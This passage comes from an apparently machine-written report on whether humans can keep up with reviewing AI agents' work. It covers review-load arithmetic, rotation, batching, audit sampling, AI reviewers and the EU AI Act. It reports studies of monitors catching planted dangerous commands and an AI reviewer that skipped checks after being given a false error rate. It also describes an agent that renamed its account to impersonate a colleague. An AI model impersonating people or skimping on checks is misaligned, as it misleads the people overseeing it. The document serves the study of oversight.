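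People's mistakes overlap too. Ghanem cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 independently written versions of one program failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. A reviewer who reads the agent's explanation before looking at the code is likely to share even more of its mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues suggest having people record their own view before they see the AI's recommendation. This takes longer and may be impractical for a thousand-line change, but a reviewer could at least write down what she expects to find.

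Adding a second person who has other work may not help. In Skitka's experiment, 48 students flew the simulator alone and 48 pairs flew it together. Both members of a pair had to watch for the aid's mistakes, but the co-pilot also had 75 multiplication problems to work on. The pairs made about as many errors as the people working alone. Watching was a side duty for the co-pilot, so the result is weak evidence about a second person with nothing else to do. Psychologists have also found that people put in less effort when they share a task.

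*Rotation* is a compromise between having permanent reviewers and making review a side duty. The developer could spend one week in five reviewing, with no features to deliver, and then return to her project. She would keep her knowledge of the code and her ability to write it. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend moving people between AI-assisted and unassisted versions of the same task, because they believe long use of AI erodes the skills needed for checking.

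Another of Skitka's experiments gives limited support for rotation. Students whose aid announced most events missed an average of 2.4 of the six it did not announce, while students without an aid missed only 0.2 of the same six. People watch more closely without an aid, but the experiment did not test whether time without it makes them more careful once they have it back. Rotation also has drawbacks. Buser notes that screeners in remote rooms lose time walking to and from the checkpoint. A developer needs time to pick up a project she has left for a week, and she may go easy on colleagues who will review her code next month.

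In a position paper, Mitchell and colleagues argue for these measures based on earlier research. The evidence for many of the measures comes from other kinds of work.

| Proposal | Relevant evidence | Tested on AI oversight? |
|---|---|---|
| Role separation | Pharmacists who handled drug alerts | No, the alerts came from conventional software |
| Rotation | Airports use it, but Buser tested breaks and session length | No |
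| Enforced breaks | No benefit in Buser's hour-long X-ray task | No |
| Planted errors | Anthropic's dangerous commands | Only as a way to measure catches |
| Training about likely errors | More checking in Kupfer and colleagues' experiment, but no clear gain in decisions | Yes, with a mock AI system |
| Rewards for careful checking | More typos found by online workers with a bonus | No |

### Asking for fewer, larger decisions

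An employer can also change what reaches the reviewer. Mitchell and colleagues argue that organisations should treat expert attention as scarce. They suggest letting the agent take specified actions without asking, and having it finish a logical unit of work before showing all the changes together to the developer, who might then make five decisions a day instead of 200.

With fewer requests, a reviewer would have more time for each, and harmful actions would make up a larger share of what she saw. She could also notice a danger that no single command reveals, such as a harmless-looking copy of the customer records followed by an upload to an outside server. In Hossain and colleagues' test of AI oversight, volunteers stopped far more unsafe requests when the prompt included the relevant history and the combined effect of the actions. However, the test changed only the information in each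 request, not the number of requests.

There is only weak evidence that reviewers check requests more carefully when they receive fewer. Claude Code users reject far more plans than commands, but plans may need changing more often. Yan found no clear benefit from cutting the number of prompts from 18 to ten. Neither result shows what would happen if the number of requests fell from 200 to five.

Filtering can also reduce safety, because the reviewer never sees the harmful actions that the filter wrongly lets through. Suppose the developer stops 15% of harmful commands when the agent asks about everything. A filter then sends her 80% of the harmful commands and lets the rest run. If she reads more carefully and stops 40% of the harmful commands she sees, she stops 32% of the total. If her attention doesn't improve, she stops only 12%. She has to stop at least 19% of those she sees for this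 filter to improve safety.

Grouping an agent's actions into larger decisions also has drawbacks. Reviewers already complain that pull requests are too big to read properly. If one action in a batch of 50 is doubtful, rejecting the batch may hold up the 49 sound ones, so a reviewer with a deadline has more reason to let the doubtful one pass. The agent should therefore let reviewers reject a single action without losing the rest.

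A short summary would make the batch easier to read but may be wrong. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers trusted an agent to follow its plan. They recommend checking an agent's account of its work against the raw record of its actions. Software could do much of that comparison and show the developer only the differences.

Reviewing actions in a batch at the end works only if someone can undo them. The developer can safely look at 40 edits to the payments page after lunch, because the old version still exists. But the agent has to stop and ask her before it deletes customer records or sends them to another company.

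## How many reviewers does AI oversight need?

None of these changes will help much if reviewers don't have enough hours. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, writes the requirement as

V × L ≤ C,

where V is the number of items that need review in a given period, L is the time a person needs to review one properly, and C is the total time reviewers have. The left side is the review load. If a team has 60 hours for a load of 100, either 40% of the work goes unreviewed or reviewers spend less time on each item.

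Naito is mainly concerned with growth. Suppose the load grows by a share g each year, while reviewers' time stays at s times the original load. The load exceeds their time after

t = ln(s) / ln(1 + g)

years. At 30% annual growth, doubling reviewers' time postpones overload by only 2.6 years (ln 2 / ln 1.3). Permanently cutting the load by 95% postpones it by 11.4 years. Hiring the same number of extra reviewers every year only delays the problem too, because compound growth eventually overtakes any steady increase. To avoid overload for good, reviewers' time has to grow as fast as the load, or the load has to stop growing.

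The mathematics is simple, and Naito calls the condition an uncalibrated hypothesis. L is hard to estimate because reviewers can shorten it, as patent examiners do when a promotion reduces the time they are allotted. An overloaded team may therefore produce worse reviews without building up a backlog.

Naito also limits the argument to fields where anyone may submit work, such as patents, court filings and academic papers. The argument excludes AI-assisted diagnosis by a fixed medical staff because a hospital controls its caseload. A company with coding agents still has to satisfy the condition, but it won't inevitably break it, because it also controls how much the agents produce.

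### Peer review at AI conferences

Academic peer review is an example of a side duty whose load has grown this way. Verma (2026) explains in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* that early-career researchers do much of the reviewing, nearly always without pay. Their careers depend mostly on their own papers.

NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, received 9,467 submissions in 2020 and 21,575 in 2025, according to its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). It received 30,709 in 2026. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026) estimates that reviewing the 2026 submissions took 184,000 hours, or 92 working years, at two hours per review. Three-quarters of that time went to papers the conference rejected.

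ACL Rolling Review's *An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle* (2026) describes what happened when there were too many submissions for the available reviewers. ACL Rolling Review organises peer review for language technology conferences. Its area chairs are senior researchers who weigh the reviews of each paper.

| | January cycle | May cycle | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 10,518 | 17,087 | +62% |
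| Reviewers | 8,633 | 10,636 | +23% |
| Area chairs | 1,415 | 1,424 | +1% |
| Submissions per area chair | 7.4 | 12.0 | +61% |

The organisers assigned more reviews to authors with several submissions and lowered the qualifications for reviewers, acknowledging that this might harm quality. They refused requests for a lighter load because they had nobody to take over the work.

Reviewer numbers sometimes keep pace with submissions. Verma reports that another conference, AAAI, tripled its committee to 28,000 people in a year when submissions roughly doubled. Gan and Gan (2026) report in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* that ICLR, a third conference, more than doubled its reviewers between 2024 and 2025 after it began requiring authors to review, while submissions rose by 60%. But the number of area chairs rose by only 32%, so each had more papers to handle. An organisation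 that counts all its reviewers together could miss a shortage of the senior people who settle disagreements.

The evidence that overloaded reviewers became careless is weak. Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, analysed the initial ratings from five years of ICLR, during which the number of reviewed papers grew from 4,833 to 40,458. They simulated which papers those ratings would select. In the simulation, a paper in the top tenth by quality had a 13% chance of rejection in 2023 and a 25% chance in 2027.

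Through 2025, however, reviewers of the same paper disagreed no more than before. Selection got worse because more papers received ratings close to the acceptance threshold, where a small difference of opinion decides the result. The largest drop in selection quality came in 2027, mostly because each paper had fewer reviews and reviewers used a coarser rating scale. These results do not show how carefully reviewers read the papers. The simulation also defines quality as whatever reviewers' judgements have in common, so it would not detect a mistake they all make.

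Restoring the 2026 number of reviews per paper would have taken about 50 more working years and raised the share of accepted papers that deserved acceptance only from 58.5% to 60.8%. Arbuzov and colleagues, in their study of NeurIPS, propose having researchers rank short summaries of the papers and fully review only the finalists. In their simulation, this selected better papers and took a little over half the time, although they had to assume how accurately people can judge a summary.

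ICLR has started limiting submissions instead. It says in *Submission policies for ICLR 2027* that in a fast-growing field "there may simply not be enough eyes". About 20% of its 2026 submissions had no author qualified to review. Authors who have never published at a major conference may now submit only one paper that has no qualified reviewer among its authors, and nobody may submit more than 20 papers. Arbuzov and colleagues estimate that the rule for new authors saves only about 4% of reviewing hours. The 20-paper limit affects hardly anyone, since fewer than 0.2% of authors had exceeded it the year before.

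### Sixty engineers and 300 changes a day

A hypothetical software company has 60 engineers whose AI agents write 300 changes a day. A proper review takes 20 minutes, so reviewing every change properly would take 100 hours a day. If each engineer can spare an hour a day, they have 60 hours, enough to review 180 changes properly or spend 12 minutes on each of the 300. The company would need about 17 dedicated reviewers to review everything properly, assuming each can concentrate on reviewing for six hours a day.

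Alternatively, the engineers could spend 20 minutes on each of the 60 riskiest changes and skim the other 240 for three minutes each. That would take 32 hours, which fits easily into their spare time.

How many faults they would catch depends on how quickly reviewers find them. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, uses a formula from the theory of searching for hidden objects, in which the chance of finding a fault within V minutes is

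1 − e^(−V/κ),

where κ is the average time it takes to find one. The table applies the formula to this company, with κ set at ten minutes.

| Arrangement | Hours per day | Faults caught |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes for every change | 100 | 86% |
| 12 minutes for every change | 60 | 70% |
| 6.4 minutes for every change | 32 | 47% |
| 20 minutes for a random fifth, 3 for the rest | 32 | 38% |
| 20 minutes for a fifth that contains 60% of the faults, 3 for the rest | 32 | 62% |

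Spending all 32 hours on a random fifth finds fewer faults than spreading them evenly, because in this formula the first minutes of each review find the most. Sorting helps only if the chosen fifth contains more than about 35% of the faults. That looks achievable, because the risk model in Meta's example put 60% of the dangerous changes in a tenth of all changes.

The formula probably overstates how much skimming catches, since a reviewer may need three minutes just to understand what a change is for. If skimming catches almost nothing, there is more reason to pick out the risky changes, but picking the wrong ones is also more dangerous.

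If the load doubles every year, the 32 hours grow to 60 in about 11 months. After two years the agents write 1,200 changes a day, and skimming them all takes 60 hours, which leaves no time to review any of them properly. A second spare hour from each engineer would delay these limits by one year. If dedicated reviewers gave every change a full review, the company would need 34 of them after one year and 67 after two, more than the number of engineers it has now. Growth this fast is realistic, as Meta's figures implied that the amount of code to review per developer had roughly tripled in a year.

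The load can also jump within a day if agents start giving each other work. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) includes oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the dangers of such systems.

The company could instead limit what it sends to reviewers. Naito proposes capping the time they spend reviewing in each period and carrying unfinished work over to the next. The company would use its records to find the workload at which mistakes become more common, keep reviewers below it, and use seeded errors to check that their work stays good. Overload would then produce a visible queue instead of hasty approvals. But the queue would grow without limit unless the company also restricted how many changes its agents submit, and a manager who wants features delivered may respond to a long queue by raising the cap.

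### Auditing a sample

Catching faults takes more time as the number of changes grows, but measuring how common they are does not. If 1% of changes are faulty, the chance that 300 randomly chosen changes are all sound is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So if careful reviewers audit 300 random changes and find nothing wrong, the company can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. In general, ruling out an error rate of q takes about 3/q clean audits, a rule Lijo applies to AI-written work.

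For large numbers of changes, the sample size is the same whether the agents wrote 30,000 changes or three million. At the company with 60 engineers, five audits a day would take 100 minutes and add up to 300 audits in 12 working weeks. That is little enough work that an employer could assign each day's audits to people with no other work that day.

The rule assumes that every audit is clean and that auditors miss nothing. If they find one fault, they need about 470 audits in total to support the same claim. If they catch only 60% of faults, they need about 500 clean audits. The result applies only to the model and the kind of work they audited, so the company has to repeat the audits when it replaces its coding agent.

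Auditing also leaves faults in the changes nobody audited. If 1% of 300 daily changes are faulty, that is three faulty changes a day. That may be acceptable for code the company can easily repair, but not if one of the three could delete customer records. Showing that the error rate is below 0.1% would take 3,000 audits that find no faults, or 1,000 hours of auditing.

### How beliefs about errors change checking

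Knowing the error rate also helps reviewers decide how long to spend on each item. In Lijo's model, a reviewer who wants to minimise the total time lost, including the time spent dealing with missed faults, should check each item for

V = κ · ln(q/q†) minutes, where q† = κ/(c − R).

Here q is the share of items that are faulty, c is the time lost if a fault gets through, and R is the time the reviewer needs to repair a fault she finds. Checking isn't worth her time if q is below a threshold, q†. In Lijo's example, finding a fault takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and missing it loses 600, so q† is 0.85%. The reviewer should spend about 12 minutes on each item if 10% are faulty, but less than one minute if 1% are.

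Better AI can therefore greatly reduce the review load, but it doesn't improve the finished work as long as the AI's error rate stays above 0.85%. The reviewer checks less as the AI improves, so faults still get through in 0.85% of items. Missed errors rise in proportion to volume, from about 2.5 a day at 300 changes to five at 600.

In the model, a side duty can also distort this choice. Suppose the developer loses only 60 of the 600 minutes that a missed fault takes up, and her colleagues and customers lose the rest. Her own threshold is then 10% (5/50). If exactly 10% of changes are faulty, she has no reason to check any of them, while her employer would want her to spend 12 minutes on each. Telling her the true error rate would not change that, because she already knows it in this example.

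Lijo also ran an experiment, with AI models as the reviewers, on what happens when a reviewer assumes the wrong error rate. One Claude model checked short financial briefs that another had drafted, each with nine figures from company accounts. Some drafts contained one planted mistake. The reviewing model could look up each figure, and its instructions counted a lookup as three minutes and a missed error as ten hours.

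When the instructions gave the true error rate of 30%, the model checked everything and no errors got through. When they gave a rate of 3% for the same drafts, it skipped about seven of its nine lookups, and 22.5% of the finished briefs contained a wrong figure. Since 30% of the drafts were faulty, it caught only about a quarter of the errors. It corrected every wrong figure that its lookups exposed, so the remaining errors were all in figures it hadn't checked.

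Checking less was sensible given the false 3% figure. Looking up all nine figures took 27 minutes, while the expected loss from not checking, if the 3% were correct, was 18 minutes. Warning the model to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified did not help. In 26 of 40 reviews, it described the 3% figure as unverified and then looked up nothing.

The experiment covered 540 sessions with one reviewing model, and Lijo notes that it provides no direct evidence about people. People may respond less to error rates, since participants in the 1993 flight simulation missed most failures even when the automation was quite unreliable. The results apply more directly to AI reviewers. Companies that use them should not tell the reviewing model that the writing model is reliable unless they have measured its reliability, and they can require a minimum number of checks whatever the stated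 error rate.

### What can AI reviewers take over?

AI reviewers are most useful when there is too much for people to read. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of planted dangerous commands, while human testers blocked 13.6%. At some companies, AI code reviewers already comment on every change.

Another suitable job is searching an agent's records for signs that it has gone wrong. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs in which several AI agents worked together. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the mistake before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. In one run, an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for information. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent 81 turns waiting for a reply.

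Wang and colleagues conclude that separate AI judges reading this evidence could detect most such failures. But they did not test such judges, and an AI model did the classification. They also studied only failed runs, so they cannot show how often a judge would interrupt a successful one. Detection is also not enough, since in 31% of the runs something flagged a problem but no response fixed it.

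Naito objects that an AI reviewer needs checking too, and that a person who relies on an unchecked one is certifying work nobody has reviewed. Sampling answers much of this objection. If people carefully audit 300 random changes that the AI reviewer passed and find them all sound, they have good evidence that most of the rest are sound too. The number of audits needed doesn't grow with the number of changes.

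The audits have to use people or tests that don't share the AI's blind spots. Another copy of the same model could miss the same faults and report that the sample has none. A model from another company may help, but it could still misunderstand an unclear request in the same way.

AI reviewers can also erode the human skill that audits depend on. Gan and Gan model an organisation that decides how much practice to give its human checkers. With a very good automated checker, the organisation has no reason to keep its people in practice, and the share of errors it catches falls from 99.3% to 21.5% when the automated checker first fails. With a weaker automated checker, the organisation catches 86.8% of errors normally and 75% after a failure.

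These figures are illustrative, not measurements. The closest field evidence comes from colonoscopy, where doctors look for growths that could become cancerous. After clinics introduced AI, doctors working without it found such growths in 22.4% of examinations, down from 28.4% before. Gan and Gan caution that changes in effort or patient mix could also explain the drop.

Some professions guard against this by requiring practice. In the United States, a nuclear reactor operator has to work at least seven eight-hour or five 12-hour shifts every three months to stay active. At the company with 60 engineers, 60 proper reviews a day would give each engineer one a day. Even if an AI reviewer could do most of these reviews, the company might keep some for its engineers so that they could still do the audits.

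The same arithmetic applies to scalable oversight. If AI takes over all the skimming at this company, the human load falls from 32 hours to 20, and the 60 spare hours last 19 months instead of 11. If the load doubled annually, a debate method that let people judge a change in five minutes instead of 20 would make the available hours last two years longer. Even a 95% cut in human time would add only 4.3 years. A lasting solution requires either that human time per item keep falling as fast as the volume rises, or that people carefully judge only a sample of fixed size.

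Developers training models can use such samples by having people judge a limited number of cases and AI judge the rest, but each hurried human judgement then does more harm.

Human attention matters most where checking a sample afterwards would be too late, as when an agent asks to delete customer records. People also need to decide what the payments page should do and how much risk is acceptable, because an AI reviewer can only check work against the requirements it has. They should settle serious accusations too.

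ICLR used both software and people to check for invented references in its 2026 submissions. *A Retrospective on the ICLR 2026 Review Process* (ICLR, 2026) describes how software compared references with databases and flagged the ones it could not find. It raised many false alarms, for example when authors had translated a title into English, so the conference rejected a flagged paper only after at least three people had looked at it. The software did most of the searching, and people spent their time on the few cases where a mistake would be unfair to an author.

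### What do laws and voluntary commitments require?

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of *high-risk* AI systems, such as those that rank job applicants. Article 14, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires companies to design these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, monitor them for anomalies and remain aware of automation bias. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support".

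Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 sets a minimum time per decision or a maximum workload. Article 14 sets a number of people only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions. Otherwise, Article 26 lets organisations decide how to organise their own resources. "Necessary support" could reasonably include enough time, since nobody can monitor a system properly at four seconds per decision, but the Act does not state this.

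The privacy association IAPP reports that teams often point to an organisational chart as proof of oversight. A chart can show who is responsible but not whether that person has time for it. A record of the number of decisions, the minutes each one needs and the hours available would be much better evidence.

These duties do not apply yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that an amendment in force since July moved their start date for the Act's listed high-risk uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Even then, they probably won't cover the developer's payments page, because writing ordinary software isn't normally a high-risk use.

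OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX made voluntary commitments in an accord with the White House on 29 September 2026. On 3 December they agreed to deadlines for four of its goals (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). Each company has until 31 December to set up its own team and hire an outside auditor to monitor its models' safety (Faisal, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, 2026). There is no penalty for missing the date. The companies also set January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026).

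The main argument for separate reviewing roles is that an internal team can make checking somebody's primary job. But a company could staff that team with very few people, and an auditor the company pays has some reason to please it. These teams and auditors will also be monitoring the companies' models, and the engineers who use those models will still have their own 300 changes a day to review.
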